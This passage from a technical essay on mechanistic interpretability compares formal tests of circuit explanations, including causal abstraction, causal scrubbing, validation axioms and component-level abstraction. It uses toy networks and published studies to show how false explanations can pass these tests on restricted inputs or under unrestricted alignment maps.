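We can still translate the circuit into the familiar algorithm, in which B₁ and B₂ record whether each pair is equal and C compares them. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₂ is 0, as it should be, since the second pair is unequal. It is harder to say what counts as an intervention. To imitate do(B₁=0), we have to fix D₁ at 0 and also replace the equation for D₂ with one that returns 1 exactly when A₃ and A₄ differ. With this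 much rewiring, the translated circuit behaves as the algorithm requires.

Many people would deny that the circuit really uses the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this intuition is about good explanation. They are inclined to accept as true that the circuit implements the algorithm, because we can use this claim to control the system, but to count it as a poor explanation if it doesn't help us predict the system's behavior in new circumstances.

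Geiger and colleagues describe a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If she has learned the general algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows. If she fails, they would conclude that the original test didn't measure the right competence, and that the internal state we had identified with "sameness" represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

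On their account, M does implement the chain Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃ on the two permitted inputs. When the prediction for (1, 0) fails, we should conclude that "it copies its second input" was a poor explanation. But their account doesn't imply Jørgensen's claim that the explanation was already wrong on (0, 0). They tie the quality of an explanation to what its users want to do with it, so someone with no interest in unequal inputs, or in modifying M, would have little reason to object to it.

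Their advice for making predictions more reliable doesn't address the two-input example either. They recommend looking for representations native to how a system works, such as directions in a layer that later parts of the network can easily read. X₃ is already about as native to M as a variable can be, and the error is in our claim about what determines its value.

Geiger and colleagues' criteria for representation also fail to expose the error. They say that an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. On (0, 0) and (1, 1), X₃ meets all three criteria as a representation of X₂. Its value always equals x₂, the output depends on it, and do(X₃=1) on (0, 0) puts M in the state it would normally be in if X₂ were 1. X₃ carries one bit of information about X₂, the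 maximum, if these two inputs are equally common, but none if all four inputs are equally common.

### Matching values and matching causes

The standard in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, seems at first to settle the matter. They start from the idea that a network's internal computations form an idealised explanation, or "ur-explanation", of its behaviour on a given distribution of inputs. An interpretability researcher tries to recover this ur-explanation, and an explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

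In their formal definition, an explanation predicts an intermediate state sᵢ at each layer i, where the network has an activation xᵢ. The explanation is explanatorily faithful over a distribution D to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at each layer for inputs from D.

If D contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), the wrong alignment meets this definition perfectly, because the intermediate values match as well as the outputs. The definition is stricter than agreement on outputs, but it still compares only values.

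Later in the same paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead require the *causal structure* of the explanation to be faithful to that of the network at each stage. The wrong alignment fails this requirement at the first link, because X₂ has no influence on X₃. The wrong explanation therefore satisfies one of the paper's formulations on the two inputs but not the other. In most cases the difference wouldn't matter, since a false link will usually produce a false value somewhere, but D contains no input on which it does.

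The rest of their account favours the stricter reading. They require mechanistic explanations to be causal-mechanistic, that is, to follow an unbroken chain from cause to effect, and contrast these with explanations that are only statistically relevant. A variable X is statistically relevant to Y if knowing X changes the probability of Y. When (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common, the probability that M outputs 1 is 50%, and it rises to 100% once we know that X₂ is 1. So X₂ is statistically relevant to the output, as it would be in any model that outputs the common value of X₁ and X₂ when they are equal, but this doesn't give us a causal chain.

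Ayonrinde and Jaburi also discuss what reasons we can have for believing a prediction. We might believe an oracle because it has been right before, without knowing how it arrives at its answers. They want interpretability to offer better reasons, based on the content of the explanation. A researcher who accepts the wrong alignment after six successful checks can rely only on its track record. The alignment's content gives her no additional reason to trust it, because the step that is supposed to connect the input to X₃ doesn't exist in M.

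They also tie understanding to compression. For example, a formula for the motion of an ideal pendulum is shorter than a list of its positions, and it gives positions that nobody has recorded. But preferring the shorter explanation does not always let us choose between rivals. "It copies its first input" and "it copies its second input" are equally short, and both reproduce the two recorded outputs.

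Finally, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that what we want to explain about a neural network is how it generalises, meaning how it uses regularities in its training data to deal with data it hasn't seen. On that view, M's outputs on (0, 0) and (1, 1) are evidence about how M generalises, which also includes what M would do with (1, 0). M remains the same model even if an analyst examines only two inputs, so an explanation of M that includes X₂ has to be correct about what X₂ does in M.

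## Do other tests of explanations catch what causal abstraction misses?

Causal abstraction is one of several formal tests of an explanation. If another test could reject the wrong alignment using only (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two-input example would show a flaw in causal abstraction, and researchers could use that test instead. If no other test could, the problem would be the restricted domain.

### Resampling what a hypothesis calls irrelevant

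*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, proposes a test called causal scrubbing. A hypothesis that only certain parts of a network matter for a behaviour implies that changing everything else won't affect that behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes as many of those changes as the hypothesis permits and measures whether the behaviour remains.

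A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph that interprets it, and a correspondence between their nodes. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset.
2. Start at the network's output and work backwards through the nodes that feed into it, its "parents".
3. If the hypothesis counts a parent as important, draw another input on which the interpretation gives that parent the same value. Compute the parent from the new input, applying the same procedure to its own parents.
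4. If the hypothesis leaves a parent out, use its value on an input drawn at random.
5. Compute the output from this mixture of values.
6. Repeat many times, and compare the average of some measure of behaviour, usually the loss (a measure of error), with its average in the untouched network.

For example, suppose we hypothesize that a node only records whether the first of three numbers is above 3. We should then be able to replace the node's value on (5, 6, 7) with its value on (8, 0, 4).

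Take the claim that M copies its second input. Let the correct answer on each input be the value that X₁ and X₂ share, so that M's loss is 0. If the claim were true, X₃ would depend only on X₂, so when the reference input is (1, 1), we keep X₂ at 1 and take the value of X₁ from an input drawn at random. Half the time that input is (0, 0), which makes X₁, X₃ and the output 0 when the answer should be 1. Likewise, when the reference input is (0, 0), the output is 1 half the time when it should be 0.

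The output is therefore wrong in half the runs, and the average loss rises from 0 to 0.5. Chan and colleagues report results as the percentage of loss recovered, where 100% means scrubbing left the loss unchanged and 0% means the network did no better than with shuffled answers. Shuffling the answers here also gives a loss of 0.5, so the wrong hypothesis recovers 0%. The correct hypothesis keeps X₁ and lets X₂ vary, which never changes the output, so it recovers 100%.

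Every value in these runs came from (0, 0) or (1, 1), but X₁ = 0 with X₂ = 1 is the input (0, 1), so causal scrubbing caught the error by leaving the restricted domain. Leaving it is reasonable because X₁ is irrelevant to X₃ under the hypothesis. Chan and colleagues describe a hypothesis as "sticking its neck out" by permitting every swap that it doesn't rule out. Anyone who objects to this swap has to admit that X₁ matters, at least in that it must equal X₂.

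The test's result also depends on what we measure. If we compare M's average *output* before and after scrubbing, the wrong hypothesis would pass, because the average is 0.5 both times.

#### The rule about arrows

Chan and colleagues require every arrow in the interpretation to match an arrow in the network's graph. M has no arrow from X₂ to X₃, so strictly the hypothesis should have been rejected before any sampling. This rule is a stricter form of the path requirement, and it can be applied without unequal inputs.

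To run the test above, we have to give X₃ a second parent that doesn't affect its value, for example by writing its equation as X₃ = X₁ + 0·X₂. This is allowed because researchers may rewrite the network's graph in any way that computes the same function on every input in its domain. They often need to, for example to split a component's output into the part that should carry some information and the part that shouldn't.

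But the freedom to rewrite can also let the wrong explanation pass. If the domain contains only equal pairs, X₃ = X₂ computes the same function as X₃ = X₁, so that rewrite is also permitted. The rewritten graph has the missing arrow from X₂ to X₃, and X₁ no longer feeds into anything. Changing X₁ during scrubbing then has no effect, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

We get the same result by treating (X₁, X₂) as a single input node. To replace the value of X₃ on (1, 1), we need an input on which the hypothesis also gives X₃ the value 1. The only such input is (1, 1) itself, so every swap replaces a value with itself. Whether causal scrubbing rejects the wrong explanation therefore depends on how the analyst draws M's graph and which inputs count as its domain. Chan and colleagues call this kind of rewriting "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach".

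#### Claiming less to score more

The test is still useful on trained networks. Chan and colleagues applied it to induction heads, components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. In a small two-layer model, one detailed hypothesis about what determines where these heads attend recovered 76% of the loss.

They then exempted several first-layer heads from scrubbing, which raised the figure to 91%. But the new hypothesis explained less about how the model works, because it left out what determines those heads' behaviour. A more specific version, in which some of the heads act as if they attended only to the current word, recovered 86%.

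In the extreme case, a hypothesis could treat every node, and all the information in it, as important. It would allow swaps only between equivalent inputs, so it would score 100% and explain nothing. A high score is therefore informative only if the hypothesis allowed swaps that could have lowered it, and the single-node version of the two-input example allowed no such swaps.

### Testing the test on known answers

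In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Thibodeau and colleagues (2023) tested how reliable causal scrubbing is. They built small synthetic graphs whose workings they knew, then scrubbed the graphs with correct and incorrect hypotheses.

One graph added four digits in a fixed order. They tried hypotheses for all 24 orders, with digits drawn at random from 0 to 9. The correct order gave a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, since the graph added those two together. Other changes raised the loss, which grew with the number of wrong steps in the hypothesis. The false hypothesis about the adder contained this kind of mistake, which scrubbing detects when the numbers vary independently.

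Another graph determined which of two numbers was larger by comparing their reciprocals, 1/x₀ and 1/x₁. The hypothesis was that it compared the numbers directly. With digits from 1 to 9, this hypothesis and the correct account both had a scrubbed loss of 0, while random labels gave 0.49.

The two procedures agree only if both numbers have the same sign. For 2 and 4, the smaller reciprocal, 1/4, belongs to the larger number. For 2 and −4, the smaller reciprocal, −1/4, belongs to the smaller number, so the graph, unlike a direct comparison, gives the wrong answer. The condition "both numbers are positive" has the same role here as "x₁ = x₂" in the two-input example. Scheurer and colleagues warn that two implementations that agree on the test set may behave very differently elsewhere, and write that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with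 it".

The claim that M copies its second input is more wrong than the direct-comparison hypothesis. That hypothesis treats the whole calculation as one step, so it can be read to mean only that something in this part of the graph finds the larger number, which is true on positive numbers. The claim about M can't be read so generously, because it specifies a cause.

#### Quicksort and mergesort again

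Scheurer and colleagues said more generally that causal scrubbing can't distinguish extensionally equivalent hypotheses, such as quicksort and mergesort, which produce the same output for every input. A reader replied that this isn't always true. If the hypothesis breaks quicksort into several nodes and the network uses mergesort, scrubbing should reveal the mismatch.

Mergesort turns the list 3, 1, 4, 2 from earlier into the sorted halves 1, 3 and 2, 4. Someone might believe that the network uses quicksort instead, and that the node holding 1, 3 holds the sorted numbers below the leading 3, which are 1, 2. The numbers below the leading 3 are also 1, 2 in the list 3, 2, 4, 1, so if this hypothesis were right, we could replace the node's value with its value from that list without changing the output. But on that list the node holds 2, 3. Merging 2, 3 with 2, 4 gives 2, 2, 3, 4, which is wrong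 for the original list.

So scrubbing can detect intensional differences if the hypothesis specifies intermediate steps. Scheurer and colleagues similarly advise making more precise claims about each activation. That doesn't help with the two-input example, where M\* already has a node for every step from input to output.

The swap has also created a new input. Joining the left half of one list to the right half of the other gives 3, 2, 4, 2, and the result 2, 2, 3, 4 is the correct answer for that list. If the domain contained only lists of four different numbers, this list would lie outside it, just as (0, 1) lies outside the domain of equal pairs.

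#### Errors that cancel

Adding the missing inputs doesn't guarantee that scrubbing will reject a wrong explanation either. Scheurer and colleagues describe a graph that returns the first of two bits, and a hypothesis that it returns the second. This is the same confusion as in the two-input example, but now all four inputs are equally common. The labels are the exclusive or of the two bits, which is 1 when they differ, so the graph gets half the answers wrong.

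The hypothesis lets us resample the first bit as long as we keep the second.

| Input | Label | Graph's output | Loss before scrubbing | Average loss after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing changes the expected loss on every input, but the increases and decreases cancel out, so the false hypothesis scores as well as the true one.

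That graph does no better than chance, but the same thing can happen in a better model. Another of their graphs adds up an array and then adds 2 by mistake. The last number in the array is −1 or 1, and the false hypothesis is that the graph ignores it. Resampling that number leaves it unchanged half the time, for an error of 2. In a quarter of the cases the change cancels the mistake, for an error of 0, and in another quarter it doubles the error to 4. The average error is 2 before and after resampling, well below the 6 that random labels give.

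Chan and colleagues had already described similar failures. For example, one head might add 10 to the score of an output while another subtracts 3 and the rest of the network adds 3. The total is 10, so a hypothesis that includes only the first head seems to account for the whole score.

Looking at the loss on each input would expose the cancellation in both of Scheurer and colleagues' examples. Chan and colleagues suggest a more general remedy, letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis. A swap then counts only if both the original hypothesis and the added details permit it. In the exclusive-or example, the adversary could add that the first bit matters whenever the second bit is 1. That leaves only the swaps between (0, 0) and (1, 0), which raise the loss on those inputs from 0 to 0.5. The loss on the other two stays at 1, so the average rises to 0.75 and no longer matches the graph's.

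However, the adversary can only remove swaps. In the single-node version of the two-input example, the hypothesis permits only self-swaps, so the adversary has no harmful swaps to single out.

### Comparing every internal step

Causal scrubbing and interchange intervention accuracy both evaluate an explanation by the network's output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) calls for testing the internal steps as well. It borrows from abstract interpretation, a computer science method that analyses what a program does by replacing its values with simpler ones.

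Suppose we divide both the network and its interpretation into the same number of steps. Let aᵢ be the network's activations after step i, with a₀ as the input. A function αᵢ translates these activations into the interpretation's symbols, and γᵢ translates symbols back into activations. The interpretation starts from α₀(a₀), and its own state after step i is sᵢ. Its rule for step i alone is hᵢ. The four axioms then require the following for every step:

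1. *Prefix equivalence*: the network's translated state matches the interpretation's state, so αᵢ(aᵢ) = sᵢ.
2. *Component equivalence*: if we translate the network's state just before step i and apply only the interpretation's rule for that step, we get the network's translated state after it, so αᵢ(aᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁)).
3. *Prefix replaceability*: if the interpretation carries out the first i steps, and we translate its state back with γᵢ and let the network finish, the network's output stays the same.
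4. *Component replaceability*: if the interpretation carries out only step i and the network does everything else, the output stays the same.

Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε over inputs drawn from a stated distribution, where ε is the error rate we tolerate. Axioms 1 and 3 don't follow from their one-step counterparts with the same ε, because errors at individual steps can add up.

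#### The axioms on the two-input example

M has two steps, one from the inputs to X₃ and one from X₃ to X₅. Under the wrong alignment, α₀ returns x₂, and the other translations leave values unchanged. The axioms then reduce to these equations.

| Axiom | Step from the inputs to X₃ | Step from X₃ to X₅ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ = x₂ | x₁ = x₂ |
| 2 | x₁ = x₂ | x₁ = x₁ |
| 3 | x₁ = x₂ | x₁ = x₂ |
| 4 | x₁ = x₂ | x₁ = x₁ |

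Six of the eight equations hold only when the two inputs are equal, and the other two always hold. If the distribution contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), the wrong explanation satisfies all four axioms with ε = 0. If the two inputs differ with probability p, each of the six equations fails with probability p, so the axioms catch the error only on inputs outside the restricted domain.

The version for arbitrary graphs is stricter in one respect, since it requires the interpretation's graph to have the same shape as the network's. An interpretation with an arrow to X₃ from X₂ but not from X₁ would fail. But Palumbo and colleagues present that version with a single input node, which here is the pair of X₁ and X₂, so both graphs have an arrow from the pair to X₃.

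#### Limiting the translations

Palumbo and colleagues also tried the axioms on Scheurer and colleagues' graph that compares reciprocals. If the translations can be any functions, the axioms accept the false explanation, because α can turn 1/x₀ back into x₀. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the translation is then doing some of the computation that the interpretation is supposed to describe. (What else unrestricted translations can make fit is a larger problem.)

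If the translations have to be linear, the axioms can rule out the false explanation. A straight-line rule can turn 1/x into x for at most two values of x. For example, 3 − 2·(1/x) gives 1 when x is 1 and 2 when x is 2, but about 2.33 when x is 3. With two numbers in the array, the rule can therefore succeed on at most four inputs. Axiom 1 can't hold with ε = 0 on a distribution with more inputs, such as one over all 81 pairs of digits from 1 to 9.

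The axioms succeed here on a restricted domain. They distinguish the two procedures even though all the numbers are positive and the outputs are always the same, because the network's intermediate values differ from the explanation's in a way that a simple translation can't hide. The two-input example has no such difference. X₃ holds exactly the value that the explanation assigns to it, and "return x₂" is already linear, so limiting the translations changes nothing.

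#### When outputs and internals disagree

Palumbo and colleagues' experiment shows why it is worth comparing internal states. They trained a small transformer to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be made true, and it was right 99.76% of the time. Their analysis suggested that the first layer reads the clauses and that 34 neurons in the second layer then test possible true/false assignments to the variables.

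They wrote two accounts of these neurons. In the simple one, a neuron becomes active if any of a certain set of assignments makes the formula true. The more complicated one uses decision trees and allows an assignment to make a neuron less active. The simple account was wrong about the neurons' combined state on up to 30.9% of formulas, and the decision trees were wrong on up to 18.2%. But replacing the network's own computation with the simple account changed the final answer at most 0.29% of the time, compared with 1.28% for the decision trees.

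A researcher who looked only at outputs would have preferred the account that described the neurons less accurately. Axioms 1 and 2 catch errors that don't affect the output, as long as the errors change some intermediate value on the inputs tested.

How much they catch also depends on when two internal states count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues tested an existing explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. When they treated internal states as equal if they had the same effects later, ε was 0.000335 for the explanation as a whole. When they instead rounded the values at the second step to one decimal place, ε at that step was 1 for Axioms 1 and 2. They concluded that the explanation doesn't fully capture the network's behaviour.

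#### Compiling the explanation

Palumbo and colleagues leave two further axioms for future work because they are hard to check. One, strong mechanistic derivability, requires that we could compile the explanation back into the original network, with the same structure and weights.

This axiom doesn't settle the two-input example if the explanation covers only equal pairs. A direct compilation of "copy the second input" has a connection from X₂ to X₃, whereas M has one from X₁. But the axiom allows any compilation that preserves what the explanation computes, and on equal pairs M computes the same thing, so a compiler could output M. The explanation fails the axiom only if "copy the second input" means the same thing on (1, 0) as on (1, 1).

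### One mechanism at a time

All of these tests follow effects through to the output at some point, whereas locally consistent abstraction checks one mechanism at a time. For each variable in the high-level model, computing the next value in the network and then translating it must give the same result as translating its inputs and then computing the next value in the high-level model. Any translation that satisfies this is allowed, as long as it leaves the output's value unchanged.

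In M\*, the check on Y₃ compares a copy of X₃ with X₅, so it passes. The check on Y₂ compares X₂ with X₃, which copies X₁. If we take all the values from a single run on (0, 0) or (1, 1), X₁ and X₂ agree, and the wrong explanation passes. The method also allows us to sample each value separately. If we draw X₁ and X₂ from separate runs, they differ half the time, and the explanation fails for the same reason it failed under causal scrubbing.

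*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) proposes a stronger relation, component-level abstraction. Under the definitions used so far, an abstraction matches up two models' answers to questions such as what the output would be under do(X₃=1). A component-level abstraction also matches up the models' components, such as their individual causal mechanisms.

This is close to what Jørgensen found missing. M\* has a mechanism that copies Y₁ into Y₂. If Y₁ stands for X₂, the matching part of M has to lead from X₂ to X₃. M has no such part, so the explanation fails before we consider any particular input. But if we describe the inputs as a single variable with the values (0, 0) and (1, 1), the matching part is the equation for X₃. The explanation then passes again, because this equation turns (0, 0) into 0 and (1, 1) into 1, which is all the copying mechanism requires.

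### Which rejections need unequal inputs?

The tests fall into groups according to what they use to reject the claim that M copies its second input.

| Test | Verdict with (0, 0) and (1, 1) as the dataset | Basis for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing, X₁ and X₂ resampled separately | rejects | runs in which X₁ and X₂ differ |
| Causal scrubbing, the pair resampled as one node | accepts | none |
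| Rule that hypothesised arrows match real ones | rejects | M's wiring |
| Axioms 1 to 4 | accept | none |
| Local consistency, values from a single run | accepts | none |
| Local consistency, values from separate runs | rejects | runs in which X₁ and X₂ differ |
| Component-level abstraction, X₁ and X₂ as separate variables | rejects | M's wiring |

No test in the table rejects the explanation by comparing values on the two inputs alone, because the correct alignment gives the same values there. Only causal scrubbing and local consistency reject it by running M, and both have to leave the restricted domain to do so. The arrow rule and component-level abstraction stay within that domain, but they require reading M's equations, and they stop working if the analyst merges X₁ and X₂ or rewrites X₃ = X₁ as X₃ = X₂.

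The arrow rule is little help in a dense network, for the same reason as the path requirement. But causal scrubbing would still catch the error if M computed X₃ = X₁ + 0.001·X₂, because resampling X₁ would change the output. So scrubbing is most useful in dense networks, where the structural tests are weakest, as long as the researcher mixes inputs.

Chan and colleagues don't resample every unimportant value separately, because they want the mixed inputs to be "somewhat reasonable" and to keep some of the correlations found in the training data, though they aren't sure which ones matter. In the two-input example, the only correlation to keep is that X₁ equals X₂, and keeping it hides the error.

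## How many rival explanations fit the same network on the same inputs?

The false explanation in the two-input example survives because nobody tests (1, 0) or (0, 1). A network with two binary inputs has only four possible input pairs, so we can test them all. In practice, many explanations usually still fit after we do, even for a network with six hidden units, so missing inputs are only part of the problem.

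### Two complete circuits in one network

The following network computes XOR, the exclusive or of its two inputs, with four hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_3 - 2h_4)$$

The answer is 1 if y is above 0.25 and 0 otherwise. The "difference half", h₁ + h₂, is the distance between the two inputs. The "sum half", h₃ − 2h₄, is 1 when the inputs add up to 1, and 0 when they add up to 0 or 2. If we delete either half, the other still gives the right answer on all four inputs. So one researcher could report that the network checks whether its inputs differ, and another that it checks whether they sum to 1, each citing a circuit that makes no errors. The network actually does both and averages the results.

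We might try to break the tie with inputs other than 0 and 1.

| Input | Whole network | Difference half alone | Sum half alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | y = 1, answer 1 | y = 0.5, answer 1 | y = 0.5, answer 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | y = 0.5, answer 1 | y = 0, answer 0 | y = 0.5, answer 1 |
| (0, 10) | y = 1, answer 1 | y = 5, answer 1 | y = −4, answer 0 |

The sum half matches the network on (0.5, 0.5) and the difference half matches it on (0, 10), so which half fits better depends on which extra input we pick. Comparing the raw values of y on the four standard inputs doesn't distinguish the halves either, because both give 0.5 wherever the whole network gives 1.

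### Counting the explanations of a trained network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations like these in trained networks. Their networks had two inputs, two small hidden layers and one output for each logic gate they had to learn. They were small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations and test each one.

They followed two strategies that researchers use on larger models. One starts with a circuit and then interprets its parts. The other starts with an algorithm and then looks for a place in the network that behaves like it. For a network that had learned XOR with three units in each hidden layer, they did the following:

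1. They listed every circuit, deleted everything outside it and checked its answers. 85 circuits made no errors.
2. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, so that the gates agreed with the activations from layer to layer. They found 45,543 readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.
3. They wrote down two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could play the part of each algorithm's variables. 159 alignments had an IIA of 100%, and both algorithms had at least one.

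The raw totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues generated 56 formulas for XOR and found that four fitted the network. Two were "not both, and at least one" and "neither 'both' nor 'neither'". These use the same neurons in the same way, and differ only in which of a neuron's two states counts as 1. The other two form a similar pair, so the four formulas amount to two procedures. But the two procedures still imply different numbers of steps in the network, and each fits in more than one place.

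### Why testing every input leaves rivals

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 valid interpretations of one circuit in that other network. The interpretations all use the same five neurons, so they differ only in what the neurons are taken to do. The differences in the list have two sources.

One source of rival explanations is the choice of where to divide a neuron's range. The first neuron in the circuit has a high activation on (0, 0), a middle one when exactly one input is 1, and a low one on (1, 1). A logic gate has only two values, so an analyst has to group the middle activation with either the high one or the low one. The neuron computes "not both" if it is grouped with the high one, and "neither" if it is grouped with the low one. The two readings therefore disagree about whether the neuron is on for (0, 1), and even an exact measurement of its activation there doesn't determine which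 grouping is right.

The other source of rival explanations is combinations of values that never occur. Call the two neurons in the circuit's second layer C and D. The output can be read as "not C" or as "D and not C".

| Input | C | D | "Not C" | "D and not C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

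These readings differ on whether D affects the output, but their outputs differ only when C and D are both 0, which no input produces. Even though we have covered every input to the network, the output neuron receives only three of its four possible input combinations. This is the same problem as in the two-input example, but one step deeper in the network. If we count readings as the same when they give every neuron the same value on every input, only six of the 24 are distinct.

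An intervention can produce the missing combination. We could take C from a run on (0, 1) and D from a run on (1, 1), then see what the network outputs. Interventions like this eliminate some rivals, but not all of them. The 159 alignments in the first network had already passed interchange interventions on every pair of inputs.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the count on many networks while varying the number of units in each hidden layer.

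| Units per hidden layer | Median number of circuit readings | Median number of perfect alignments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped circuits containing more than about 70% of the network. They also left out networks for which they found no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

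Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. In networks with three units per layer, trained on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four. Beyond four, the change was no longer statistically significant. A network with less spare capacity presumably has less room for duplicates such as the two halves of our example. This is some reason to hope that large models, which learn many tasks, contain fewer rival explanations than their size suggests. But they also have far more units, and nobody can list their circuits to find out which effect is stronger.

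Adding noise to the training inputs didn't eliminate rival explanations either. It cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. Méloux and colleagues even found several explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate.

They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, so they searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the network's answers on the training images. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

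### When the alignment map does the computation

Méloux and colleagues counted alignments that read each variable directly from neurons. Many researchers also allow alignments that first transform a layer's activations with an invertible function φ, such as the rotation in distributed alignment search, and then assign the new coordinates to variables.

If φ can be any invertible function, we run into the result from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* mentioned earlier, its Theorem 1: any algorithm for a task is an input-restricted abstraction of any network that performs the task. In other words, there is some φ under which the network responds exactly as the algorithm predicts whenever we swap in values that inputs can produce. The theorem has five assumptions:

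1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. Whichever layer we start from, we can get any output by choosing that layer's activations.
4. The network has enough units and layers to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit per layer left over.
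5. The network gives the right output on every input.

The adder and its false hypothesis, that the network first computes S, the sum of the first two numbers, show how the proof works. With (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the hypothesis predicted 14 after the swap and the network gave 12. Now suppose that the hidden layer has extra units that preserve the whole input, as the second assumption requires. We can then build a φ that makes the hypothesis succeed:

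1. Give every input its own code, and let φ put that code into every new coordinate. On the base, all coordinates contain the code for (1, 3, 5). We assign one of them to S. It doesn't contain a sum, but the alignment map can decode it to (1, 3, 5) and then add 1 and 3.
2. Perform the swap. The coordinate for S now contains the code for (4, 5, 6), while the others still contain the code for (1, 3, 5). No input produces this mixture, so we are free to choose which activations φ turns it back into.
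3. Use the two codes to work out what the hypothesis predicts. The source gives S = 4 + 5 = 9, the base supplies the last 5, and the total is 14.
4. Turn the mixture back into activations from which the network outputs 14. The activations for (1, 3, 10) will do, if we change them too slightly to affect the answer. The change keeps φ invertible, because two different cases must not share the same activations.

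The network now outputs 14, as the hypothesis predicts, and we can do the same for every other pair of inputs. But φ did the addition, and the network only had to keep the inputs distinct and output the number that φ selected.

If φ is unrestricted and the assumptions hold, the interventions test nothing beyond whether the outputs match. Quicksort would count as an abstraction of a network that runs mergesort. More inputs wouldn't help, because the theorem already covers every input. The false explanation passes here because the map is complex, whereas in the two-input example the map was very simple and a false explanation passed because inputs were missing.

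### Random networks and unfamiliar names

The proof shows that a suitable φ exists, but not that anyone could find it. The experiments in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* therefore used training to search for one. The first experiments used a network with three hidden layers on the pair-matching task, with each single item replaced by a list of four numbers.

With a linear φ, the algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted the first two layers much better than the third. A researcher might take this as evidence of where the network stores the two comparisons. With a non-linear φ, the algorithm fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so the fit no longer gave evidence of where the comparisons are stored.

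The researchers then replaced the trained network with one that had random weights. With the most complex φ, the best of five attempts still reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a random network doesn't perform the task. But the score is more worrying here, because an untrained network has no procedure for comparing pairs for φ to uncover.

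The same result appeared in Pythia, a family of language models. In the task, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model completes the sentence with the recipient's name. The algorithm's only internal variable records the order in which the names appear. At every model size tested, a non-linear φ aligned this algorithm perfectly with a model that had random weights. It also aligned the algorithm, though less closely, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

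In the pair-matching task, an algorithm that first copies the first item could not be aligned with the network, and its IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of φ. The paper attributes this to the limited size of φ, which could fit 1,000 training examples with an IIA of over 99% but not 1.28 million. Which algorithms we can align in practice therefore depends partly on how large a φ we are willing to train.

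All the scores except that 99% come from interventions held out of φ's training, so φ hadn't simply memorised the test cases. However, the test cases were of the same kind as the training cases. When the researchers trained φ on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. They suggest that this sort of generalisation might distinguish a real discovery about a network from a memorised pattern. If so, the way the test inputs differ from the training inputs matters, because the same method succeeded on new sentences but failed on new names.

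### What could cut the rivals down?

Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if we only want to predict or control a network. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. However, the explanations must agree about everything we plan to do to the network. If the output is "not C" under one explanation and "D and not C" under another, they disagree about whether we can safely delete D.

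#### Linear maps

To reduce the number of rival explanations, we have to add a requirement, most commonly that φ be linear. This requirement blocks the construction behind Theorem 1. Palumbo and colleagues also used linear translations to rule out a false account of a graph that compares reciprocals.

The linearity requirement depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* lists evidence against this assumption, such as studies in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear search may miss a variable that a network stores non-linearly and so reject a true explanation, but if we lift the restriction, we may accept a false one.

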